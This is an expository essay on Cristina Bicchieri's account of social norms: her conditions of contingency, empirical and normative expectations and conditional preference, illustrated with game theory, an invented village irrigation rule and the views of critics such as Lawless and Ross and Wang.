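# Bicchieri's Conditions for Following a Social Norm: Empirical Expectations, Normative Expectations and Motivation

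## What was Bicchieri's account of social norms meant to explain?

Social norms are the informal rules of a group, such as returning favours, waiting your turn, leaving a tip and not staring at strangers. Neighbours may gossip about a person who breaks one or shut her out, but no court enforces them. Social scientists have long disagreed about why people obey such rules, and some doubt that the rules affect behaviour much. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, has worked on an answer since the early 1990s. She holds that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should follow it.

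An early version of the account appeared in Bicchieri's *Rationality and Coordination* (1993). *The Grammar of Society* (2006) set out the full theory, with evidence from social psychology and experimental economics. *Norms in the Wild* (2016) is closer to a manual for people who want to change harmful practices. Guala recounts in his *Review of Cristina Bicchieri’s Norms in the wild* (2017) that the book grew partly out of a UNICEF training project on practices, such as child marriage and open defecation, that had persisted despite more traditional policies.

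*The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of the 2006 book, starts with an example about bribery. In a certain country, many people think it wrong to bribe an official and the law forbids it, yet bribery is widespread and people put up with it. A citizen who we know condemns corruption has the chance to pay an official for a favour. Bicchieri thinks we probably can't say whether she will pay. Her personal standards and the law discourage bribery while common practice encourages it, and people use the word "norm" for all three. To predict what she will do, we would need to know which parts of the situation affect her choice.

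A case from the Basel Institute on Governance (2020), an anti-corruption organisation, illustrates the gap. A patient offers a health worker a gift. The worker thinks it is wrong to accept, but she believes that her colleagues routinely accept such gifts and that most of them think this is fine. A survey of personal opinions alone will count her as an opponent of gifts and miss two beliefs that may lead her to take one.

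A norm's effect on society doesn't by itself explain why a given person follows it. Bicchieri argues in *Norms in the Wild* that corruption can persist even when it does enough damage to bring a society near collapse. The benefits of a useful norm don't guarantee that people will follow it, either. If knowing the benefits of cooperation were reason enough to cooperate, nobody would dodge taxes while using the public services that other people's taxes pay for.

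### Upbringing or punishment?

The sociologist Talcott Parsons gave one older explanation in the mid-twentieth century. He wanted to know how people who pursue their own satisfaction manage to live together in an orderly way. He proposed that children absorb their society's shared values from parents and others close to them until those values become part of their personality, a process sociologists call internalisation. An adult who has internalised a norm wants to comply with it and feels guilt or shame at the thought of breaking it, so nobody else has to punish her.

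The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), an entry that Bicchieri co-wrote, draws three predictions from this theory:

- Norms will change very slowly, and only through intensive social interaction.
- People's beliefs about what they ought to do will match what they do, and when the beliefs change, behaviour will follow.
- Once a person has internalised a norm, her expectations about other people's conformity will make no difference to her own.

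Several studies count against the predicted match between belief and behaviour. In 1934 Richard LaPiere reported a sharp contrast between the widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States and the tolerant behaviour he witnessed there. Allan Wicker's 1969 work pointed to further inconsistencies between what people say one should do and what they do. Parsons's theory ought to work best for norms learned in childhood, as honesty typically is, yet Freeman and Ataöv found in 1960 that beliefs about honesty were uncorrelated with behaviour. When Warner and DeFleur studied racial discrimination in 1969, they found that the best predictor of behaviour was a person's belief about what society says one should do, rather than her own view of what one should do.

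Attitudes can still predict behaviour when the two correspond closely, as Bicchieri concedes in a footnote to *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild*. Asking someone whether she values honesty is a poor way to find out whether she will pad an expenses claim, but asking what she thinks of padding expenses claims might work better. Some research on racial prejudice also suggests that people's normative beliefs guide them more in lasting relationships than in the brief encounters typical of experiments, so experiments may understate the link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the evidence mixed and criticises many studies for failing to separate a person's own view of what is right from her belief about other people's views. Still, approval does not govern conduct reliably, which Parsons's account requires it to do.

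The speed at which norms change is a further problem for him, and to my mind no easier to explain away.

Within a few years, smoking in public without asking went from normal to unacceptable, and sexual mores have also shifted quickly. If people followed norms because of dispositions formed in childhood, the same adults should not change that fast. People also pick up new norms easily when they marry or move from student to faculty member. Bicchieri allows that Parsons's theory may still describe moral rules, such as the rule against hurting someone for no reason, which most people follow whatever others do.

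Economists have tended to prefer another explanation, in which people obey norms because of what will happen to them if they don't. The political scientist Robert Axelrod counted a pattern of behaviour as a norm if people regularly follow it and are punished when they don't. The sociologist James Coleman identified a norm with the set of sanctions that steer behaviour. Bicchieri explains in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) that, on this view, a norm limits a person's choices much as a budget does. The person compares the gain from breaking the rule with the likely penalty, and complies if the penalty is larger.

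This view has an advantage over Parsons's because it allows that a person can comply with a rule she does not value. It also explains bribery better. A citizen who disapproves of bribes may still pay one if officials are seldom prosecuted and refusing means waiting months for her permit. But the view predicts that compliance will decline when sanctions are clearly absent, and Bicchieri objects that people often comply anyway. Her example is a traveller who tips at a motorway diner, even though he will probably never see the waiter again and would face no penalty for not tipping.

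A defender of sanctions can reply that the traveller punishes himself through guilt. This reply assumes that he has internalised the norm. Bicchieri answers that a man with a firm personal rule about tipping would tip consistently, yet the same man may leave nothing in a foreign country. The example is weak evidence on its own because, as she grants, a traveller abroad may be unsure which norm applies. Anonymous choices in a laboratory are a better test.

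Punishment also needs explaining. Scolding or shunning someone burdens the person who does it, while everyone else enjoys the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Axelrod's solution was a "meta-norm" requiring people to punish those who fail to punish, but somebody then has to enforce the meta-norm.

Bicchieri's more basic complaint is that the sanctions view leaves out what other people do. If naked sunbathing is banned, a bather who fears the fine has a decisive reason to keep her swimsuit on, even if everyone around her has undressed. Social norms don't usually work that way. People can intelligibly excuse themselves by saying "I stopped paying my dues because nobody else pays", without mentioning a penalty. Bicchieri allows that fear of sanctions moves some people, but denies that it is the only motive for following a norm.

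### Why behaviour alone does not identify a norm

Bicchieri rejects defining a norm as whatever most people regularly do, although that definition might avoid these disputes. Her counterexample is brushing one's teeth. Most people do it every morning, but she has her own reasons for it and would continue if everyone else stopped. By contrast, she would not even try to ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Both cases would show a regular pattern of behaviour, so to tell them apart, one has to ask what people would do if their expectations about others changed.

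Prohibitions make the difficulty worse, because a successful prohibition leaves nothing to observe. If nobody in a town touches strangers during conversation, there may be a rule against it, or the idea may never occur to anyone. Some behaviour also makes sense only as a response to a norm that nobody is seen to follow. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described how the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and later claim a favour in return. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would conclude that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though that norm explains why they hid.

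The Ik also show why social norms can't be defined just by listing people's normative beliefs. They knew what reciprocity required but arranged their lives so that they never had to reciprocate. Bicchieri therefore defines social norms by both what people expect of one another and what they would prefer to do given those expectations. She offers this definition as a "rational reconstruction", a model precise enough to yield predictions, and accepts that people often follow norms without thinking.

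### The games

According to Guala, Bicchieri first became interested in norms because of a puzzle about cooperation, which game theorists usually present through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Bicchieri's version has the following payoffs, with Self's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
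| Self defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players care only about their own payoffs. If Other cooperates, Self gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Other defects, Self gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Self gets more by defecting in either case, and Other faces the same choice. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. A player who switches to cooperation on her own lowers her payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to defection. So expecting the other player to cooperate gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate.

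Yet many people cooperate in such situations. Theorists have often explained this by adding concerns such as altruism or a taste for equality to the players' payoffs, whereas Bicchieri explained it by social norms.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of a *mixed-motive game*, a situation in which people's interests partly conflict but all could gain by acting together. Bicchieri's 2006 definition applies to situations of this kind, where someone can gain by breaking the rule.

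A *coordination game* has at least two equilibria, and the players share an interest in reaching one of them. In Bicchieri's example, two people want to spend time together, but one prefers golf and the other opera. Each gets 2 from going to their own favourite together, 1 from going to the other's favourite together, and nothing from going alone. An expectation about the other person is enough to settle the choice here, because if Self expects Other to play golf, Self does best to play golf too. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game for those who follow the norm.

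Many experiments on her account use a simpler set-up, the *dictator game*. The experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money to divide with another participant. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it. The recipient cannot refuse the offer or retaliate, so fear of the recipient's reaction is not a plausible reason for an anonymous dictator to give some of the money away.

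## What exactly are the conditions, and is motivation one of them?

An anonymous dictator who gives money away may be following a norm of fairness, or she may simply be generous. To tell these apart, we need a definition of what a person must know, believe and prefer to count as following a norm. Bicchieri's definition in *The Rules We Live By* has four conditions: contingency, empirical expectations, normative expectations and conditional preference. "Motivation" is not on her list, although short summaries sometimes include it.

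### The 2006 definition

An invented village makes the definition easier to follow. A hundred adults share an irrigation ditch, and there is a rule that everyone turns out on the first Saturday of the month to clear it. Each villager would rather stay at home while the others dig, but everyone does better with a clear ditch than with a blocked one, so this is a mixed-motive game. In Bicchieri's notation, the rule is R, cleaning days are situations of type S, and the villagers are the population P. R is a social norm in P if enough villagers meet both of these conditions:

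1. Contingency: the villager knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
2. Conditional preference: she prefers to follow R in those situations, provided that (a) holds and that either (b) or (b′) holds.
   - (a) Empirical expectations: she believes that enough of P follow R in situations of type S.
   - (b) Normative expectations: she believes that enough of P expect her to follow R.
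   - (b′) Normative expectations with sanctions: she believes that enough of P expect her to follow R, want her to, and may reward or punish her.

Bicchieri calls the people who meet both conditions *conditional followers* and writes P_cf for the set. The choice between (b) and (b′) allows for differences between people. One villager may dig because she believes her neighbours think she ought to. Another may dig only if she also believes they might praise her for it, or gossip about her if she stays at home.

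Contingency requires villagers to know that the rule exists and to recognise which situations it covers. A newcomer who has never heard of cleaning day is not a conditional follower, even if she would gladly dig once someone told her about it. Bicchieri points out that a norm of revenge usually does not apply after an accidental death, and that a norm of returning favours may not apply if the favour was a bribe. People can take advantage of such limits, as when a villager accepts the rule but insists that a collapsed bank is a job for the council.

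Wang (2022), in *Normative Expectations and Subjective Beliefs*, identifies contingency with a belief about what other people do. This looks like a mistake, because a villager can know about cleaning day and believe that nobody takes part any more. If contingency included the belief that others comply, she would not meet this condition, and the definition could not cover a norm that people know but have stopped following.

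### Where motivation fits

Someone can know a rule and have both expectations without complying. In Bicchieri's example, a person cutting a cake knows the rule of equal slices, expects others to follow it and believes they expect her to follow it too. She may still be tempted to cut herself a bigger piece, especially if nobody is watching. If she cuts equal slices anyway, Bicchieri infers that she prefers to follow the rule. This preference is conditional because she would lose it if she believed that others ignored the rule or did not expect her to follow it.

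Expectations can also exist without affecting what people do. People in Pittsburgh expect one another to wear coats in winter, but they would wear them anyway, just as they would brush their teeth. Bicchieri therefore counts coat-wearing as a shared habit, not a social norm.

The usual short form of the account has three conditions: empirical expectations, normative expectations and motivation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri and her co-authors come close to this when they attribute compliance to a conditional preference and the beliefs that others will conform and that they approve of conforming. The short form leaves out contingency and replaces the conditional preference with "motivation".

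The word "motivation" can mislead by suggesting something separate from the two beliefs. The preference already refers to them, since the villager prefers to dig *if* enough others dig and enough of them think she should. The word can also suggest a particular reason for complying, such as fear of gossip or respect for the neighbours' wishes. Two villagers with these different reasons can have the same conditional preference, and both count as conditional followers. So motivation is one of the conditions if the word means having the preference, but not if it means the reason behind the preference.

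Wang's thesis has a different set of "three kinds of condition". They concern which beliefs people hold, whether those beliefs are consistent, and whose behaviour and opinions the beliefs are about.

### A norm can exist while few people follow it

Bicchieri separates whether a norm exists from whether people follow it. A norm exists if there are enough conditional followers. A population follows the norm if enough of them also have the required expectations, and so prefer to comply. She calls conditional followers who meet this condition *followers*. The set of followers, P_f, is a subset of the set of conditional followers, P_cf.

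Whether a conditional follower becomes a follower depends on her *threshold*, the share of others she must believe comply, or expect her to comply, before she prefers to comply herself. Thresholds differ between people, and Wang notes that one person's may differ between norms. Bicchieri doesn't assume that everyone knows how many others comply, so people may disagree about this too. If a conditional follower believes that enough others comply and expect her to, she prefers to comply even if that belief is false.

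Suppose 80 of the 100 villagers are conditional followers. All 80 believe that nearly everyone thinks they ought to dig, so only their beliefs about turnout can change whether they dig. The table shows what each group does when the villagers expect 65 people to come and when they expect 30.

| Villagers | Number | Turnout they need to expect | If they expect 65 | If they expect 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
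| Conditional followers with low thresholds | 15 | 15 | Dig | Dig |
| Conditional followers with middling thresholds | 45 | 40 to 60 | Dig | Stay at home |
| Conditional followers with high thresholds | 20 | 80 or more | Stay at home | Stay at home |
| People who dig whatever others do | 5 | None | Dig | Dig |
| People who stay at home whatever others do | 7 | No number is enough | Stay at home | Stay at home |
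| People who have never heard of the rule | 8 | Not applicable | Stay at home | Stay at home |

If the villagers expect 65 people to dig, 60 of the conditional followers prefer to dig. Together with the 5 who always dig, they make up the expected 65. Bicchieri doesn't say how many people are enough for a norm to exist or for a group to follow it. If half the village is enough for both, the norm exists because 80 villagers are conditional followers, and the village follows it because 60 of them are followers.

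Then a false rumour spreads that only 30 people came last month. The 45 villagers with middling thresholds stay at home, and the number of followers falls from 60 to 15. Nobody's conditional preference has changed, so there are still 80 conditional followers and the norm still exists, but the village no longer follows it. Correcting the rumour a month later may not help, because villagers who count heads will by then find only 20 people at the ditch, which is too few to meet the thresholds of the 45 who left.

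People must have the expectations for a norm to affect what they do, but a norm can exist without them as long as enough people know the rule and would prefer to follow it if they had the expectations. Bicchieri is not entirely consistent about this. Near the start of *The Rules We Live By* she makes a norm's existence depend on people expecting that enough others follow it, and later she writes that norms have no reality beyond such beliefs. But just after the formal definition she states that a rule can be a norm for a population that is not currently following it. She also contrasts social norms with conventions, which exist only while people follow them. The formal definition is the better guide to her view.

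The distinction matters to anyone who wants the villagers to dig again. After the rumour, a credible promise from 60 villagers to come next time could be enough. But if piped water had made the ditch useless and the 80 no longer wanted to dig even if others came, the norm would no longer exist, and news about turnout would not bring them back. An observer who saw only a nearly empty ditch could easily confuse the two cases.

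Bicchieri thinks the required size of P_cf is partly a matter for research. She expects nearly everyone to be a conditional follower when a norm is well entrenched or the group is small, but allows for far fewer when the norm is new or people think it unimportant.

Bicchieri's definition has the odd consequence that a rule nobody has ever followed could count as a social norm, provided that enough people know it and would follow it if they had the right expectations. She accepts the parallel result for descriptive norms, so "walk on the left" and "walk on the right" can both be descriptive norms in a town where everyone keeps right. Such cases are probably rare among social norms, since people usually learn a rule from others who follow it.

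### Whose behaviour and opinions count?

The 2006 definition concerns what people believe about the population P. In *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri replaced P with the *reference network*, the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to a person's decision about a given rule. There, she defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe that most people in their reference network follow it and that most people in their reference network believe they ought to.

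A person's reference network may be far away. Bicchieri describes a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years when he killed his daughter for "dishonouring" him. She argues that he cared only about the honour code of his relatives and friends in his home village, and that his Italian neighbours and co-workers were not part of his reference network. A reference network may also be small. In Sierra Leone, a new mother may be convinced that colostrum, the first milk after birth, is good for her baby, but still withhold it if her mother-in-law and the older women disapprove.

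The philosopher Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, thinks the new term changes little, because people already deferred to the views of some part of the population under the earlier definition. A footnote to Bicchieri's 2006 chapter partly supports this, since it allows for one group imposing a norm on another. But the man in Milan would be hard to fit into a definition limited to the population around him, and a researcher who surveyed his neighbours would learn nothing about the norm he was following.

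The new wording raises another difficulty, because "most" suggests more than half, yet some of the villagers need to expect only 15 people at the ditch. It seems best to read "most" as shorthand for whatever number meets a person's threshold. Even then, a head count can miss that some members of a reference network can influence a person more than others, as a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. For example, a mother-in-law may have more influence than ten cousins.

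The 2016 sentence is also clearer about which kind of expectation it means. To "expect" someone to dig can mean predicting that she will or thinking that she should. Lawless notes that the 2006 wording allows either reading, whereas the 2016 wording refers plainly to what people believe ought to happen.

### Following a norm without thinking

Bicchieri's rational reconstruction only has to predict how people's behaviour would change if their beliefs changed in a specified way, so it doesn't matter that nobody works through a list of conditions on the way to the ditch.

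Bicchieri's definition does not require conscious thought because she treats beliefs and preferences as *dispositions*, tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. A man who tells the truth out of habit may never have considered whether he would carry on if he found that people systematically lied. If someone asks him, he may realise that he would start lying too. In that case his preference for honesty was conditional all along, even though he had not known it. Bicchieri borrows a similar point from the philosopher David Lewis, that a habit can remain under a person's rational control if she would drop it as soon as it stopped serving her desires.

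Automatic compliance is therefore not a counterexample. A villager who has gone to the ditch every month for thirty years without thinking about it is still a conditional follower if she would stop once she noticed that she was digging alone. If another villager noticed that she was digging alone, believed that nobody expected her to dig any more, and still preferred to dig, her preference would not be conditional on her expectations. If most of the village were like her, the rule would not be a social norm by Bicchieri's definition, however faithfully people followed it.

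Asking people what they would do, however, is an unreliable way to discover their dispositions. Bicchieri cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argue that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their behaviour and so often explain it with plausible theories. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people became less likely to help someone in distress as the number of bystanders grew, but were unaware that the bystanders had affected them. A man who predicts that he would keep telling the truth among liars could be just as wrong about himself. Changing what people expect and observing what they do is a safer test.

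The account could also become too easy to defend. Bicchieri holds that small changes of context can alter a person's preferences, and that a norm influences people only when something in the situation brings it to mind. If a conditional follower with the right expectations did not follow the norm, a defender could always reply that nothing had reminded her of it. To rule out this reply, researchers have to state beforehand which cues they think will bring the norm to mind.

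Bicchieri discusses the psychology of such cues, but her definition doesn't depend on any particular mental mechanism. In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Kelly and Davis instead try to explain social change through the evolved psychological mechanisms people use to think about norms and pass them on, and they contrast this approach with hers.

### Do practices come before attitudes?

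Bicchieri describes a norm as reducible to the beliefs and desires of the people who take part in it. Lawless thinks this gets the order wrong, because people form their beliefs and desires within existing social practices.

He adapts an argument that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made against the theory that laws are the commands of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. A parliament can issue commands only because legal rules already determine who its members are and how they make laws. Those rules can't all be commands of the same parliament, or the explanation would be circular.

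Lawless puts the reference network in the place of the sovereign. The new mother in Sierra Leone defers to her mother-in-law about feeding a baby. Presumably, norms about families determine who counts as a mother-in-law and why her opinion carries weight on this subject. If Bicchieri's definition covers those norms too, people follow them partly because of what some further reference network thinks, perhaps the village elders. The elders' authority then needs the same kind of explanation, and so on without end.

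Lawless objects to stopping the regress by saying that people simply care about the opinions of those around them, or of those strong enough to hurt them. He argues that norms help determine whose opinions matter in a community, as racism and sexism show, and that lasting power to coerce people generally depends on norms that authorise it.

The regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants the definition to explain where social authority comes from, but a smaller one for the definition itself. For the feeding rule to count as a social norm, mothers must care what their mothers-in-law think, but Bicchieri doesn't have to explain why they care. The explanations might also support one another. Mothers-in-law may have authority partly because the elders uphold it, and the elders may have authority partly because mothers-in-law and others defer to them. Each person's expectations would then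 rest on other people's, which is how Bicchieri already thinks norms persist. But this reply doesn't explain how the arrangement began, and Lawless is right that each new villager finds it already in place.

His other argument is harder to answer. Some norms give people powers instead of telling them what to do. If a man asks the woman behind him to save his place in a queue and she agrees, he can reclaim it when he returns. No norm requires her to agree, but without norms about queues no one could save a place. People can also lack a power without anyone forbidding them to use it. Lawless cites the philosopher Quill Kukla's example of a sexist workplace where staff treat a woman manager's orders as requests. They act as if they can choose whether to comply, though they don't scold her for giving orders.

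A defender of Bicchieri could try to translate powers into ordinary rules of conduct, such as "if someone has saved a man's place, let him back in". Lawless objects that no list of rules could cover every way of using a power. In some settings, for example, a manager can give an order by asking a question or catching someone's eye. A power also explains why several duties go together, which a list of separate rules would not.

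Bicchieri can accept much of this, because her 2006 definition covers only rules for mixed-motive games. The people further back in the queue have a reason to object when the man returns, and her conditions can explain why they let him in. But they must know what saving a place is before they can expect one another to respect it. The definition's contingency condition takes this knowledge for granted, and Lawless's argument shows how much knowledge the condition can include.

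He himself proposes that social norms belong to shared ways of representing people and actions, such as treating a woman who breastfeeds a newborn as a bad mother. Such a practice has force to the extent that people go along with it and refuse to follow competing ones. Its force still depends on individuals, through what they express in words and actions, whatever they privately think.

### Attributing beliefs and preferences from outside

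Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, accept that norms depend on beliefs and preferences. But they argue that social scientists tend to treat these as private inner states that one must infer from behaviour. They prefer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we make sense of someone's behaviour by attributing beliefs and preferences to her. The attributions summarise how she is disposed to act, including how she would answer questions, and a brain scan alone could not reveal them. People learn to take the same stance towards themselves.

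This fits well with Bicchieri's appeal to dispositions. Ross and Wang use it to reconcile her account with the economist Timur Kuran's work on *preference falsification*, in which people publicly support something they privately dislike because they fear the consequences of being honest. Kuran used the idea to explain why support for Communist regimes in Eastern Europe collapsed so quickly in the late 1980s. People felt free to stop pretending once they saw how many others had been pretending too.

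Kuran's model seems to require a true preference hidden behind the false one. Ross and Wang answer that "private" usually means relatively private. People express one preference among people close to them or like-minded strangers and the opposite in public, because they have more than one reference network. A villager might mock cleaning day among her friends and defend it at the village meeting. A researcher trying to find out whether she is a conditional follower would then have to consider which group she has in mind when she answers.

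Ross and Wang also discuss students who drink heavily because they overestimate how much other students drink. These students may have no opinion about whether students ought to binge, and they seldom expect to hear anyone say that they should. Ross and Wang present this mismatch between the two kinds of expectation as a problem for a unified model of norms. But under Bicchieri's definition, if students don't believe that others think they ought to binge, bingeing is not a social norm that they follow. It may be a descriptive norm, a pattern that people prefer to follow on the sole condition that they expect others to follow it.

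Ross and Wang disagree with Bicchieri most sharply about moral rules, which she thinks people normally follow whatever others do. They doubt that such rules are common enough to matter much to social science. They argue that if someone announced that signing documents in green ink was morally wrong, and nobody agreed, people would conclude that the speaker had misunderstood what morality is. They add that both supporters and opponents of female genital cutting tend to see the practice in moral terms. If Bicchieri's account excluded every rule that people moralise, it would exclude this practice, which is one of her own leading examples.

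The green-ink case shows only that people rarely invent moral rules alone. Bicchieri's claim is about what a person who already accepts a rule would do if everyone else abandoned it. Genital cutting is a stronger example. A mother may describe the practice as a moral duty and still give it up once she believes that other families have done so and no longer expect it of her. An observer could not have told from her moral language that her preference was conditional.

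## What must a person believe about others, and why are both beliefs needed?

Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm only if they believe both that others follow it and that others think they should too. A mother who gives up genital cutting because other families have dropped it, and no longer expect it of her, has lost both beliefs. People form the two beliefs in different ways, and one can be true while the other is false, but they are easy to treat as one because they usually come and go together.

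### What other people do

An empirical expectation is a belief about how others will behave. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri says it comes from experience. A person who has long seen others follow a rule in a certain kind of situation takes the present situation to be of that kind and infers that people will follow the rule again. A villager who has seen about sixty neighbours at the ditch every month for years will expect about sixty on Saturday. She may also think they ought to come, but the condition requires only the prediction.

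Some rules govern conduct that nobody else sees, so people have to judge from its consequences whether others comply. Bicchieri's example is a norm against sex before marriage. Neighbours can't observe whether unmarried couples abstain, but they hear about teenage pregnancies. Suppose a town has 100 unmarried couples and three pregnancies a year. If the neighbours assume that half of the couples who have sex will conceive within the year, they infer that six couples are breaking the norm. If contraception has cut the rate to one in twenty, the real number is sixty.

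The neighbours' mistake can keep the norm going. Some couples will abstain because they think nearly everyone else does. Others know that people expect them to abstain, but would do so only if they risked gossip or punishment, which they can avoid by being careful. The town may then keep endorsing the norm in public while a large share of its couples ignore it. Bicchieri conjectures that norms about private conduct outlast other norms for this reason, and that they may collapse quickly once people learn how many have been breaking them.

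When behaviour is public, expectations match it more closely, partly because they influence what people do. Bicchieri compares norms to a stock market in which everyone comes to believe that prices will crash within a month, so they all sell and prices crash. Similarly, villagers who expect a good turnout at the ditch come themselves, which helps produce one. The couples' behaviour is secret, so it can change a great deal without anyone revising their expectations.

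### What other people think one ought to do

A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, which philosophers call a second-order belief. It is easy to confuse with several other thoughts. A villager might think any of the following about cleaning day:

- "I ought to dig." This is a personal normative belief, her own view of what is right.
- "My neighbours think I will dig." This is a belief about their predictions.
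- "My neighbours think I would be wise to dig, since my field floods first." This is a belief about their practical advice.
- "My neighbours think I have a duty to dig." This is a normative expectation.

Predictions are the easiest to rule out. If the villager has dug every month for ten years, her neighbours will predict that she will dig again. But people can predict an action without thinking that anyone ought to do it, just as the police may expect a burglar to break in again.

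Practical advice is harder to separate because people also express it with "ought". In Bicchieri's example, we think a driver ought to keep to the right-hand side of the road because otherwise she may kill someone or die herself, and we assume she wants neither. This is a prudential "ought", which recommends a means to something the person already wants. When we think that someone cutting a cake ought to cut equal slices, we mean that fairness requires it, even if she would rather have a big slice. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would blame someone for acting otherwise. If a woman keeps her pension out of the stock market while all her friends invest, they may think her overcautious, but they won't think she has wronged anyone.

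Driving is an awkward example by that test. People blame a driver who ignores the rules of the road because he endangers others, as Bicchieri notes later in the chapter. Many drivers therefore have a normative expectation about keeping right as well as a prudential reason to do it. Her example of a trader on the floor of a stock exchange is clearer, because a trader who uses the wrong hand signals loses a sale but nobody condemns her for it.

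The most important distinction is between what a person believes others think and the person's own view. A father may believe that his community thinks girls should marry as soon as they reach puberty, and he may agree or privately object. If he objects, Bicchieri predicts that he will still act on his belief about the community.

Some experiments provide evidence against Bicchieri's view. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review research on games that people play once and anonymously, such as the dictator game, and conclude that people who act unselfishly in these games are mainly following their own standards of right and wrong. They call beliefs about what others approve of "injunctive norms", which correspond roughly to Bicchieri's normative expectations. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Schram and Charness in which dictators heard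 what a group of uninvolved people thought they ought to do. As Capraro and Perc report it, the advice made dictators more generous only when their choices were public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the advice in this experiment affected choices, but omits the finding that is awkward for Bicchieri, that it did not make dictators more generous when their choices were private.

In another experiment, Capraro and colleagues asked people what they personally thought was the morally right thing to do before they played the dictator game. The question strongly affected how much they gave, and the effect carried over to a later Prisoner's Dilemma. So personal normative beliefs can affect behaviour when something draws attention to them. But most of these people probably thought that others would approve of giving too, so we can't tell from this result what they would have done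 if the two beliefs had conflicted. The Schram and Charness result is more of a problem for Bicchieri's prediction, because it suggests that many people care about others' opinions only when others can see what they do. The prediction is therefore more likely to hold for a wedding, which the whole community will notice, than for an anonymous choice at a computer.

### A norm that most people dislike

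People are often wrong about what others would do. In the early 1970s, Robyn Dawes asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, people who donate blood without pay typically expect others to donate only if they are paid well.

Errors of this kind can sustain an unpopular norm. Bicchieri imagines a community where many women find the veil unpleasant and don't believe anyone has a duty to wear it. Every woman wears one in public, and nobody admits to disliking it. Each woman takes the others' veils as a sign of deep religious conviction and concludes that they think she has a religious duty to wear one too. So she wears hers, and her neighbours conclude that she thinks the same of them.

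This is a case of *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately reject a rule but each believes that the others accept it. The women's empirical expectation is true, since nearly everyone does wear a veil. Their normative expectation is false, but it affects them just as a true one would. Bicchieri offers the case as a possibility, without survey evidence, and many women wear the veil out of conviction. The case shows why she leaves personal approval out of her definition, since this norm would already have disappeared if it needed most people's approval.

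Each woman fails to guess that the others are like her, and Bicchieri explains this mistake by the evidence each of them has. A woman can see what the others wear but not what they would prefer to wear, and nobody will tell her, because anyone who spoke up might be shunned or ridiculed. She knows that she is giving in to pressure. But people tend to attribute their own behaviour to circumstances and other people's to what those people believe and want, a bias that psychologists call the attribution error. She therefore treats her own dislike, the only private opinion she knows for certain, as an exception.

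Telling everyone the truth might not end the practice. Suppose a survey finds that 80 of the 100 women in a village dislike the veil. Before a woman stops wearing it, she has to trust that figure and believe that the others will stop too, because if she goes out bareheaded alone, she will face whatever punishment the remaining 20 can arrange. Bicchieri calls this a double credibility problem and thinks people can solve it, for example by publicly pledging to change together.

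### Removing one belief at a time

Bicchieri's reason for requiring both expectations comes out most clearly if we take away one of them and ask what is left.

A person may follow a descriptive norm when she believes that others follow it but not that they think she ought to. Bicchieri's example is wearing the miniskirt, which Mary Quant introduced in the 1960s. A woman who already owned long skirts and trousers spent money on a miniskirt because she wanted to be in fashion. The trendsetters didn't care whether she copied them, and nobody would have thought she had failed in a duty if she had kept wearing her old clothes.

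Someone who wants to dress as others do will wear a miniskirt if she expects others to wear them. With a social norm, expecting others to comply can instead discourage a person from complying. If a villager is certain that sixty others will clear the ditch, she can stay home and it will still be cleared. A selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces the same temptation. Something has to counteract it, and Bicchieri thinks the belief that others think one ought to cooperate can do so.

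But this argument shows only that a person needs some further reason to comply, and that reason could be her own. For example, a woman might clean a shared bathroom only if her flatmates take their turns. She thinks it fair to do her share when others do theirs, and she doesn't care what they think of her. Economists have built models of people like this, whose preferences depend on what they expect others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these models assume a single fixed idea of fairness, whereas ideas of fairness differ between groups and situations. That is a good objection to the models, but it doesn't affect the example, because the woman could have learned her idea of fairness from any group.

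The 2006 definitions also fail to cover her case. Her rule is not a descriptive norm, because Bicchieri defines descriptive norms for coordination games, and each flatmate would rather leave cleaning the bathroom to the others. But her preference doesn't depend on a normative expectation either, so she isn't a conditional follower of a social norm. If most people were like her, Bicchieri would be wrong about what sustains many norms of cooperation. We need experiments to find out how common such people are.

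A person may believe that others think she ought to follow a rule without believing that they follow it themselves. Bicchieri describes a man who has seen people lie openly, and has been lied to so often that he expects more lies. Someone then convinces him that people expect him to tell the truth. Bicchieri thinks he would regard this demand as illegitimate and feel no guilt about lying. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large group of thieves moves into a scrupulously honest community. In time, people stop expecting honesty from one another and see no reason to be honest themselves.

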